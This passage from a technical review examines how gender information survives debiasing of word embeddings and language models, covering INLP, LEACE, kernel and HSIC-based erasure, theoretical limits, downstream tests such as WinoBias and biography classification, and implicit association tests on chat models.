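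Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that some of the remaining neighbour bias reflects topic, as when "chemist" stays close to other scientific words.

The neural network's 85% shows that gender was still in the vectors. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, the type of classifier in the 2019 test, did no better than chance. Someone who ran only that classifier would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

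INLP also changes inherently gendered words and names, which Hard Debias leaves gendered. The nearest neighbour of "robert" changed from "richard" to "pattinson", and that of "sophia" from "anna" to "hagia". Yet the correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and people's ratings on SimLex-999 rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising and guessed that many words contain a gender component unrelated to how people judge similarity.

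*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that a single well-chosen projection blocks linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while leaving similarity scores closer to their original values. INLP's higher similarity scores therefore probably come from the extra directions it removes rather than from blocking the classifier. INLP did better on WEAT, but most of its effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer recover gender.

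A variant in *Shielded Representations* uses a neural network in place of the linear classifier. In each round, the program approximates the network near each word with a linear classifier and moves the word to that classifier's decision boundary. This method lowered the neighbour correlation for professions further than INLP did.

### LEACE and equal averages

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at gender if and only if the male and female words have the same average vector. One projection can therefore be enough to stop them from recovering gender.

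One half of the proof shows that if male and female words have the same average vector, no linear classifier can have a lower total penalty than giving every word the same score. A linear classifier gives each word a score $w \cdot x + b$, and training minimizes a penalty for wrong scores. The usual penalties are convex, which means that the average penalty over several scores is never lower than the penalty at their average. Replacing each word's score with the average for its gender therefore can't increase the total penalty. If the two groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so this replacement gives every word the same score.

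The condition also leads to a formula for erasure. Let $\delta$ be the average male vector minus the average female one, $\mu$ the average of all the vectors, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. For two groups and an invertible $\Sigma$, the LEACE formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^T \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^T \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

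LEACE moves every vector parallel to the line between the two averages. The fraction in front of $\delta$ is exactly 1 larger for the male average than for the female average, so both averages move to the same point. Among all linear maps with a constant shift that achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance.

LEACE needs no repeated training and removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues compared the two methods on parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", in BERT, a Google language model that computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word. With 18 categories, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. After INLP had removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

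LEACE removes only one dimension when there are two groups, so it would probably leave most neighbours in place, as Hard Debias does. Belrose and colleagues did not run the neighbour count.

### Equal averages with separate neighbourhoods

A lot of gender information can survive when the averages are equal. As an invented example, suppose word vectors have only two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the words form four tight clumps of equal size.

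| Topic of the clump | Original lean | Position | $xy$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | male | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Warfare | male | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Fashion | female | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Childcare | female | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The male words and the female words both average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and a linear classifier trained in the usual way would give every word the same score. But the curve $xy = 0.5$ separates the groups perfectly, with one branch cutting off the sport corner and the other cutting off the warfare corner.

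A word's nearest neighbours all come from its own clump, so sporting words have a PMN of 100% and fashion words a PMN of 0%. K-means with two groups would put neighbouring corners, such as sport and fashion, in the same group and score 50%. INLP produced a milder version of this pattern in GloVe. Linear classifiers and clustering were close to chance, but the neural network and the neighbour count still detected a lot of gender information.

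The theorem is about the penalty that training minimizes, not the accuracy of every possible line. Someone who knew the labels could still get three of the four clumps right by drawing the line $x + y = 1$ and calling everything beyond it male.

### Erasure with kernels

In the four-clump example, adding $xy$ as a third coordinate would let a flat surface separate the groups, and a linear method could then erase the difference. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied this idea to GloVe. A kernel is a function that gives the dot product two vectors would have after gaining such extra coordinates:

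$$\kappa(u,v) = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$$

Here $\Phi$ adds the coordinates. Some kernels correspond to infinitely many coordinates, but the program never has to compute them all. The method erases gender in the extended space, then trains a neural network to produce ordinary word vectors whose extended versions match the erased ones.

Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted the words' gender lean with more than 99% accuracy. The table gives their accuracy afterwards.

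| Kernel used for erasure | Classifier with the same kernel and settings | Classifier with the same type of kernel but other settings | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| RBF | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

The protection mostly works against the classifier it was designed for but fails against others, even closely related ones, and combining several kernels did not help. This is because each kernel adds its own set of coordinates. Erasure with a polynomial kernel of degree two can, at best, give both groups the same averages for $x$, $y$, $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$, so a classifier that uses $x^3$ may still find a difference. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that such methods protect only against classifiers that are linear in the same extended space.

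The experiment also casts doubt on whether the RBF classifier's failure after INLP shows that the gender information was gone. In this experiment, an RBF classifier recovered gender with 96% accuracy after linear erasure of a single direction. INLP deletes many more directions, which could explain the different result, but the classifiers' settings may also differ, and a poorly tuned RBF classifier can miss information that remains.

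Nonlinear erasure reduced word associations no more than linear erasure did. The WEAT effect size for names with science and arts fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 with every kernel Ravfogel and colleagues used, including the linear one.

### Nonlinear methods from 2025 and 2026

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that hiding a concept such as gender from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information is intractable, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain gender in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the task as largely an open problem.

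Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, directly targets the statistical dependence between vectors and gender. It measures this dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between kernel features of the vectors and of the gender labels. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if vectors and gender are independent, in which case no classifier can predict gender better than chance. A neural network changes the vectors in several rounds, lowering their HSIC with gender while keeping their HSIC with the original vectors high. A second version also uses task labels, such as people's professions.

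Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, also use HSIC for erasure but preserve the remaining information differently. An encoder turns each vector $x$ into a new vector $z$. A decoder then reconstructs $x$ from $z$ and the gender label $c$. Training minimizes

$$\text{average of } \|x - d(z,c)\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(z,c)$$

where $d$ is the decoder and $\lambda$ sets the weight of erasure. Since the decoder receives the gender separately, $z$ can lose it without making the reconstruction worse.

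They tested the new method on BERT vectors of short biographies from 28 professions. After erasure, gender accuracy was about 56%, which is roughly chance for this data, and a classifier named the right profession for about 74% of the biographies. At the same level of erasure, profession accuracy with Obliviator was about 56%, or 61% with profession labels. On vectors from LLaMA, a newer language model, the new method kept profession accuracy at 81%, but gender accuracy was about 63%.

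These vectors represent whole biographies, so the results don't show what would happen to the neighbours of "nurse" in a word embedding. The guarantee also holds only if training achieves perfect reconstruction and full independence, which it may not, and if everything else in a vector is independent of gender. Professions are entangled with gender, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases one cannot erase all the gender and keep all the rest.

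### The limit that correlation sets

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what perfect erasure can keep:

$$I(Z;X) \leq H(X \mid A)$$

The left side is the information that the erased vectors $Z$ carry about the originals $X$. The right side is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains given the gender $A$. If all 26,189 words of the filtered Google News vocabulary are equally likely and half lean male, identifying a word takes 14.7 bits, and perfect erasure could keep 13.7 of them.

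The one-bit limit doesn't measure how much meaning is lost. One way to reach it is to pair each male word with a female word and give both the same vector. This loses one bit whether "nurse" shares its vector with "paramedic" or with "quarterback", even though "nurse" is much closer in meaning to "paramedic".

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how erasing gender can hurt performance on a particular task. As an invented example, suppose a linear score gives each of 100 nurses a 1 and each of 100 surgeons a 0.

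| Group | People | Original score | Score after equalizing the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 90 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Male nurses | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeons | 20 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Male surgeons | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Women average 0.82 and men 0.11, so the original score predicts gender even though it depends only on the job. Subtracting 0.71 from every woman's score makes the averages equal, which satisfies the LEACE condition. But within each job, men now score 0.71 higher than women, so anyone who knows a person's job can infer their gender from the score. Female nurses and male surgeons, who make up 170 of the 200 people, are now only 0.29 apart.

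Other ways of equalizing the averages would give different numbers but would not remove the conflict. As He and colleagues prove, if job and gender are correlated, a linear score with equal averages for men and women must either stop separating the jobs on average or differ by gender within at least one job. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) extends LEACE to preserve the covariance between the vectors and the task label. This keeps the linear signal for the job, so by the same proof it leaves gender readable within at least one job.

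*Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested four image models on photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes. For all four models, classifiers could still detect the erased attribute within groups of photographs that shared the other attribute. The paper's alternative, Task-Conditional LEACE, erases only the differences within each group. In the example, it would remove the difference between male and female nurses but keep the difference between nurses and surgeons. One could still guess that a nurse is probably a woman, but a linear classifier could not learn anything more about the nurse's gender from the vector.

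Ravfogel and colleagues used a similar idea in 2020, when they applied INLP to biographies and trained each round's classifier on people from a single profession. A version for word embeddings could erase gender differences within health care, for example, while keeping the difference between health care and football, so "footballer" could keep its football neighbours. But every word would need a topic label, and the result would depend on how narrow the topics were.

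## Whether the leftover bias changes what applications do

Gender information in word vectors harms nobody until a program uses it to make decisions. Gonen and Goldberg's warning about résumé screening therefore holds only if gender can still be recovered from the debiased vectors, a program trained for another task learns to use it, and the program's decisions then differ between men and women. Their experiments tested only whether gender could be recovered. Later studies trained programs on debiased vectors and found that the vectors often affect how unequally a program treats men and women, though debiasing sometimes increases the inequality.

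### The limit that recoverability sets

Suppose a program makes a yes-or-no decision about each person from vectors alone. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the best possible gender classifier on the same vectors, averaged over men and women. Then

$$|P(\text{yes} \mid \text{man}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{woman})| \leq 2a - 1$$

If the best classifier guesses gender from the vectors with an accuracy $a$ of 0.9, acceptance rates for men and women can differ by up to 80 percentage points. With an $a$ of 0.6, they can differ by up to 20. If the gap were any larger, one could guess a person's gender from the decision more accurately than the best classifier can. The gap can also be zero. For example, a program that relies only on programming experience may accept men and women equally often, even if their gender is easy to read from the vectors.

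The limit applies to vectors that represent people, whereas the 2019 tests classified single words. A résumé contains hundreds of words, so many weak gender associations could add up, or a few explicit words like "she" could outweigh them all.

### Classifying occupations from biographies

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote that applications could use their debiased vectors "without amplifying gender bias". Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested this on about 397,000 short biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. They trained a neural network to predict each person's occupation, using GloVe vectors that stayed fixed during training. For each occupation, they compared the shares of women and men the network classified correctly, then averaged the absolute differences. They also trained a simple classifier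 to predict gender from the network's last internal layer.

The researchers tried Hard Debias in its usual form, which leaves words like "he" and "she" gendered, and in a stronger form that treats every word as neutral, so "he" and "she" end up with the same vector. For comparison, they deleted gendered words from the biographies.

| Method | Occupation accuracy | Average gap between women and men | Gender accuracy |
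|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 9.1 points | 86% |
| GloVe, gendered words deleted | 80.4% | 7.0 points | 68% |
| Hard Debias | 80.7% | 11.9 points | 88% |
| Hard Debias on every word | 81.7% | 6.9 points | 66% |

The usual form of Hard Debias increased the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and that in ordinary GloVe their noisy gender components mask the clearer signal from "he" and "she". Hard Debias removes the noise and keeps the signal. The explanation is plausible, but gender accuracy rose by only two points, and the researchers report no repeated training runs.

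Deleting the gender direction from every word, without merging pairs like "he" and "she", also left a gap of 10.3 points, larger than with ordinary GloVe. Merging the pairs without deleting the direction reduced the gap to 8.0 points. "He" and "she" evidently differ in more than the gender direction, and the network can use those other differences.

The stronger form still leaves most stereotyped neighbours in place, because it changes the similarity between two neutral words no more than the usual form does. Gender accuracy nevertheless dropped to 66%. Always guessing the more common gender would give about 54%, so some information remains. But the network's last layer represents occupations, and many occupations are mostly male or mostly female. Based on the dataset's counts, guessing gender from occupation alone would be correct about 63% of the time. Hidden cues therefore seem to add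 little in this experiment. The remaining gap of 6.9 points is partly chance, since random errors don't cancel in an average of absolute differences and some occupations include few men or few women.

### Pronouns and job titles in WinoBias

Coreference programs identify which words in a text refer to the same person. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias to test whether such programs rely on stereotypes about jobs. In a typical sentence, a physician hires a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients", and a second version replaces "he" with "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both versions, so an unbiased program should do equally well on them.

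WinoBias contains 3,160 sentences about 40 occupations, labelled stereotypical or anti-stereotypical according to US employment figures. The bias score is the difference between a program's F1 scores on the two groups. F1 combines precision and recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the original study, the researchers replaced names in a neural coreference program's training text with placeholders. The program then had a gap of 21.3 points with GloVe vectors and 7.9 with Hard Debias. Adding a gender-swapped copy of the training text reduced the gap to 1.1. Over 80% of the people with gendered pronouns in that text were men, so the program could learn stereotypes from it even with perfectly neutral vectors.

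Other researchers used the same program to compare debiasing methods. In *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021), Dawkins then tried several methods in a newer program, which also uses ELMo, an early language model whose vectors depend on context. Dawkins left the ELMo vectors unchanged. The table gives results for sentences without grammatical cues to the answer.

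| Vectors | Older program, stereotypical | Older program, anti-stereotypical | Gap, older program | Gap, newer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| Hard Debias | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 | 7.4 |
| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 | 2.3 |
| Double-Hard Debias | 66.0 | 58.3 | 7.7 | not tested |
| RAN-Debias | 61.4 | 61.8 | 0.4 | 19.6 |
| INLP | not tested | not tested | not tested | 10.0 |

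Zhao and colleagues report the older program's results for GN-GloVe, Wang and colleagues for Double-Hard Debias, and Kumar and colleagues for RAN-Debias, which pushes biased neighbours away. Yang and Feng report that half-sibling regression reduced the GloVe gap by 93%, to about 2 points.

RAN-Debias almost closed the gap in the older program. The score on stereotypical sentences fell by 14.8 points and the score on the others rose by 15.8, so the average hardly changed. One would expect this if the program had stopped using gender as a clue, since that clue helps with stereotypical sentences and hurts with the others.

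In the newer program, however, RAN-Debias had the largest gap of the four debiasing methods. ELMo may be part of the reason, because *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) found that ELMo vectors carry gender bias into coreference. But GN-GloVe had a gap of 2.3 points alongside the same ELMo vectors, so ELMo can't be the whole explanation. None of these comparisons includes how much the gap varies between training runs, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

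WinoBias also provides little evidence about stereotyped neighbours. A program fails the test by linking "she" to "secretary", the direct association that Hard Debias removes. The test's creators warn that it can show that a system is biased but may not show the absence of bias.

### A test without gendered words

Dawkins's own test comes closer to Gonen and Goldberg's concern. In "The doctor liked the nurse because they were beautiful", "they" refers to the nurse. Swapping the two jobs makes the doctor the beautiful one. Neither sentence contains a gendered word, so a program that does better on the first, stereotypical version may be linking "beautiful" to "nurse" through their shared female associations.

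Dawkins also measured this link in the vectors by taking the adjectives' average cosine similarity with stereotypically female jobs and subtracting their average cosine similarity with stereotypically male jobs.

| Vectors | Accuracy gap | Gap with gender-swapped training text added | Link between adjectives and female jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17.4 | 6.4 | 0.064 |
| Hard Debias | 14.3 | 27.0 | 0.047 |
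| GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate | 18.3 | 2.4 | 0.066 |
| RAN-Debias | 10.2 | 10.0 | 0.040 |
| INLP | 22.4 | 8.3 | 0.017 |

GN-GloVe and Hard Debias had nearly eliminated the WinoBias gap or cut it by three quarters, but they made little difference here. This is the best direct evidence that hidden associations can affect an application. Dawkins concludes that methods aimed at indirect bias do no better than the others, but the results are more mixed. RAN-Debias had the smallest gap without changes to the training text, and INLP had the largest.

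The gap is larger when the link in the vectors is stronger, except for INLP, which has the weakest link and the largest gap. Adding gender-swapped training text reduced the gap for most vectors but nearly doubled it for Hard Debias, which suggests that the results are unstable.

The test also lacks a control. All its adjectives are stereotypically female, so a gap could arise simply because the program tends to link "they" to "nurse" rather than "doctor", whatever the adjective. Sentences with neutral adjectives, such as "tired", would help rule this out.

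### Whether embedding scores predict task bias

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) used hundreds of trained models to look for a general relationship between bias in vectors and bias in tasks. They made word2vec and fastText vectors more or less biased, either by removing stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training text or by moving chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart in the finished embedding.

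They then used the vectors for English coreference, tested on WinoBias, and for detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For hate speech, they compared the program's precision and recall on tweets about different groups. A program with lower recall for abuse aimed at women, for example, misses a larger share of that abuse.

They tested only one embedding measure, WEAT, with three English tests of gender bias and new Spanish tests of bias about gender and migrants. They did not test the neighbour count or the projection onto a gender direction, so the paper's title is broader than its evidence.

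Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the application that held across all the tasks and settings. Coreference showed a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. For English hate speech, WEAT and the recall gap were positively correlated when the researchers edited the finished vectors and negatively correlated when they edited the training text. Neither Spanish task showed an overall positive correlation. They advise other researchers to measure bias in the application itself.

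Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that mismatched words explained the missing correlations. WinoBias is about jobs, while the standard WEAT lists contain words like "algebra" and "poetry". When Katô and Miyao filled WEAT with the jobs and pronouns from WinoBias, its rank correlation with the WinoBias gap across 45 embeddings was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard lists. For gender bias in hate-speech detection, the correlations were only −0.14 to 0.33 even with matched words.

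The high correlations are less surprising than they look, because the experiment changed and tested the same associations. Katô and Miyao moved pronouns and jobs closer together or further apart in the embeddings, or edited sentences that contain them, and then tested whether a program links the same pronouns to the same jobs. The results are good evidence that direct associations affect coreference, but the experiment didn't test associations between neutral words. The WinoBias gap was still around 10 points for vectors with a WEAT score of zero, so some of it had another source.

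Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out Hard Debias and GN-GloVe because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that neither changes a word's neighbours much. They expected such methods to improve WEAT scores without changing task bias. But on WinoBias, Hard Debias halved the gap in one study and reduced it by three quarters in another, even though it leaves most of a word's neighbours in place.

### Retraining on a debiased model

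After a developer debiases a model for one task, someone else may reuse its internal vectors for another. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, tested whether the bias then returns. They used RoBERTa, a language model, to turn each biography into a vector, and a classification layer to predict the person's occupation from that vector. They debiased the training data rather than the vectors and trained the whole system. Then they froze RoBERTa and retrained only the classification layer on the original, biased data.

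They also measured how easily a classifier can learn gender from the vectors. Listing the genders of $n$ people takes $n$ bits if one has no information about them. The researchers trained a classifier on growing portions of the data and used it to predict each new portion. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to person $i$'s actual gender before training on that person, then

$$\text{compression} = \frac{n}{-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_i}$$

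A compression of 1 means that the vectors don't help, and a compression of 4 means that each gender label takes a quarter of a bit to encode on average. Accuracy measures only how well the classifier does after training, whereas compression is also higher if the classifier needs fewer examples.

The table shows how closely the system's errors followed stereotypes. For each occupation, the researchers calculated the difference between the shares of women and men classified correctly. They then correlated this difference with the percentage of women in the occupation.

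| Debiasing of the training data | Compression | Correlation before retraining | Correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Repeating examples to balance the genders | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Dropping examples to balance the genders | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Deleting names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

When the researchers retrained the classification layer, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.70 for dropping examples, the method that had looked best before retraining. Its compression of 3.57 had indicated that gender was still easy to learn from the vectors. But another score, which compares the true occupations of men and women for whom the system predicts the same occupation, rose only from 1.22 to 1.32, far below the 9.70 of the system without debiasing.

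In coreference, only part of the bias returned. Training on gender-swapped text reduced the WinoBias gap from 6.6 to 2.3 points, and retraining on the original text raised it to 3.7. Compression accounted for 82% of the variation in this gap before retraining and 71% afterwards. A version of WEAT for context-dependent vectors accounted for 25% before and less than 1% afterwards. However, the systems mostly fall into two groups, trained with or without gender-swapped text, so the high percentages largely reflect that one difference. In occupation classification, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in the stereotype correlation before retraining and 30% afterwards.

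A model can have high compression without having learned a stereotype. A RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the 4.12 of the fully trained system. The biographies contain words like "he" and "she", and even an untrained network passes on enough of this information for a classifier to use.

### A risk for later users, or a poor guide to a given system

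The retraining study by Orgad and colleagues gives the strongest support for treating leftover gender information as a hazard. A developer who publishes vectors can't foresee what others will train on them, and training on biased data rewards a new classifier for using any gender cues in the vectors. But the study used whole biographies and a language model, so it supports Gonen and Goldberg's argument only by analogy.

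van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, provide evidence of a causal effect within one model. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia and then applied INLP to its input vectors, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. After three rounds, the model's sentence vectors showed much less gender bias, and its ability to predict text had hardly suffered. Their test checked whether a sentence about a nurse, for example, is more similar to the same sentence about a woman or about a man. This is still a comparison of vectors, so the experiment shows that bias passes from one part of a model to another, but not that it changes a decision about anyone.

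There is also good evidence that recoverable gender is a poor guide to how a particular system behaves. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa's vectors untouched and trained only the classification layer, on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The correlation between errors and stereotypes was just 0.15, even though all the gender information was still in the vectors. The effect of RAN-Debias also reversed between two coreference programs, so a good result in one system may not carry over to another.

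Researchers also disagree about newer language models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) finds that bias carries over to tasks when both measurements use the same metric, while *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) finds that association scores do not reliably predict biased decisions.

The two positions are compatible, because the gender information recoverable from the vectors limits how unequal decisions can become but doesn't determine how unequal they will be. Publishers of general-purpose vectors have reason to worry about that limit, since it applies to every later use. An employer with a finished screening program should instead compare its decisions for men and women directly. Whether percent male neighbours correlates with gaps in decisions is unknown, because none of these studies compared the two. One could test this by removing names and pronouns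 from the text and repeating the biography experiment with embeddings that differ mainly in their neighbour correlations.

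## Hidden gender associations in later language models

Computing percent male neighbours (PMN) requires a single vector for each word. GloVe and word2vec provide one, but ELMo, BERT and the large language models that followed compute a new vector each time a word occurs. "Nurse" gets one vector in a report on a pay dispute and another in a novel. Its neighbours therefore depend on the sentence it came from and on the sentences used to compute vectors for the other words.

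A word's vector can also pick up gender from the sentence around it, as "nurse" can from "she" in "the nurse said she was tired". *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* reports that one can predict the gender of a nearby pronoun from ELMo's vector for an occupation word, with 14% higher accuracy for men than for women. Male entities were nearly three times as common as female ones in ELMo's training text. If "nurse" has many female neighbours in ELMo, the cause could be a stereotype about nursing or the pronouns in the chosen sentences.

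### The 2019 tests on ELMo

Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, adapted Gonen and Goldberg's tests within weeks of the original paper. They chose ELMo because BERT splits some words into pieces, which they would have had to combine into a word vector. For each word, they drew a random sentence from about 465,000 lines of news text and took ELMo's vector for the word in that sentence. They ran each test ten times with new sentences. Gonen supplied the lists of biased words, so the male and female labels in the clustering and classifier tests come from an older embedding with fixed vectors.

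| Test | ELMo, average | ELMo, range over ten runs | Google News, original | Google News after Hard Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, most biased words | 70.1% | 69.1–71.3% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, unseen words | 85.6% | 83.3–88.4% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias, professions | 0.89 | 0.80–0.96 | 0.747 | 0.606 |

ELMo looks much less biased than the Google News vectors on the first test and more biased on the last. Its direct bias was also lower, at 0.03 compared with 0.08. Basta and colleagues write in their abstract that contextual vectors are less biased than standard ones, even when the standard ones have been debiased, but they conclude that they cannot say clearly whether contextual vectors increase or reduce bias. The conclusion is the better summary, because K-means splits words along their largest difference,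 which in ELMo may have more to do with the sentences the words appear in than with gender. The classifier also did almost as well on ELMo as on vectors treated with Hard Debias.

The correlation of 0.89 isn't directly comparable with the other two. Basta and colleagues searched for neighbours only among the few hundred professions on their list, not among 26,189 words, and do not report how many neighbours they counted. They excluded sentences with words like "she" when they measured direct bias, but do not mention doing so for the neighbour test. Changing only the choice of sentences moved the correlation by as much as 0.16, more than the 0.14 by which Hard Debias lowered it in the Google News vectors. A single run on a contextual model could therefore easily hide or exaggerate the effect of debiasing.

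### BERT and first names

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* debiases BERT with further training, in which it has to predict missing nouns without using gendered words, and missing gendered words without using the nouns. The researchers then gave it sentences with a missing pronoun, such as "The engineer informed the client that ... would need more time". For most occupations, the probabilities of "he" and "she" were much closer than before.

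The researchers tested BERT with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) rather than the clustering or neighbour tests. SEAT is a version of WEAT that places each word in a simple sentence and compares the sentences' vectors. The association of male and female names with career and family hardly changed after debiasing. Its effect size went from 0.477 to 0.429 and remained significant. The same association had remained after most debiasing of older embeddings. But the paper concludes that SEAT is not an effective measure for BERT, because its results change erratically when the sentences contain more context.

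The paper's finding that female names stay close to stereotyped professions comes from its word2vec vectors, not BERT. When the researchers trained word2vec to tell male, female and neutral words apart, stereotypically female names stayed close to "nanny" and "hairdresser", while other words associated with women moved away. The evidence is a pair of word clouds, which may help guide further study but doesn't establish a general pattern.

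### Word associations in models that pass bias tests

Developers usually train chat models further to avoid offensive or stereotyped answers, a step known as alignment. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stereotypes remain after this training. GPT-4 did very well on existing tests. For example, when a question about gender lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4 chose "can't answer" 99.8% of the time.

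Their own test, like WEAT, adapts the Implicit Association Test. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, such as "wedding" and "office", and asks the model to write one of two names, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word. Suppose Julia receives $F_J$ family words and $C_J$ career words, and Ben receives $F_B$ and $C_B$. The score is then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{F_J}{F_J+C_J} + \frac{C_B}{F_B+C_B} - 1$$

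The score is 1 if the model follows the stereotype for every word, about 0 if it assigns the names at random, and −1 if it always does the opposite. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities subjects, so the score is $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Their preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), lists the average scores over 50 runs. One of the tests, on power, pairs names with words like "leader" and "supporter".

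| Model | Career and family | Science and humanities | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The associations are strong in GPT-4 and the two Claude models and mostly weak in the small ones. Bai and colleagues write that the science stereotype appeared in all eight models "without exception", but the confidence intervals for the three smallest models include zero. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a small model is fairer, since the model may just be worse at the task.

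This parallels the 2019 argument, because a less direct test finds associations that the usual tests miss, but the measurements differ. Bai and colleagues examined the words a model writes, whereas Gonen and Goldberg compared vectors. Bai and colleagues' prompt also names a man and a woman, while the neighbour count uses only neutral words. Because the model has to choose between "Julia" and "Ben" for each word with no other information, a stereotype is the most obvious way to complete the list. A model could use a stereotype in this task without using it to rank applicants.

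To test whether the associations were related to decisions, the researchers asked models to write profiles of Julia and Ben and then decide who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Most models tended to give Ben the management workshop. In GPT-4, the odds of a biased decision were 2.7 times as high for each one-point increase in the association score, averaged over all the stereotypes. However, GPT-4 produced its word list and its decision in the same prompt, so the list could have influenced the decision. When the researchers instead asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 answered yes for women studying science 91% of the time and for women studying humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller gap than in the forced choice.

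They also compared GPT-4's answers with WEAT scores computed from vectors. GPT-4's own vectors are not public, so they used two of OpenAI's separate text-embedding models instead. The correlation was 0.36 across individual prompts and 0.72 across stereotypes. Stereotypes that are strong in the embedding models' vectors therefore also tend to be strong in GPT-4's answers, but this doesn't show what GPT-4's internal vectors contain.

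### When reasoning reduces the associations

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with and without this reasoning. For GPT, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3.

| Model | Career, without and with reasoning | Science, without and with reasoning | Power, without and with reasoning |
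|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.99 → 0.23 | 0.64 → 0.28 | 0.58 → 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.00 → 0.03 | 0.60 → 0.10 | 0.70 → −0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 → 0.69 | 0.57 → 0.64 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.75 → 0.74 |

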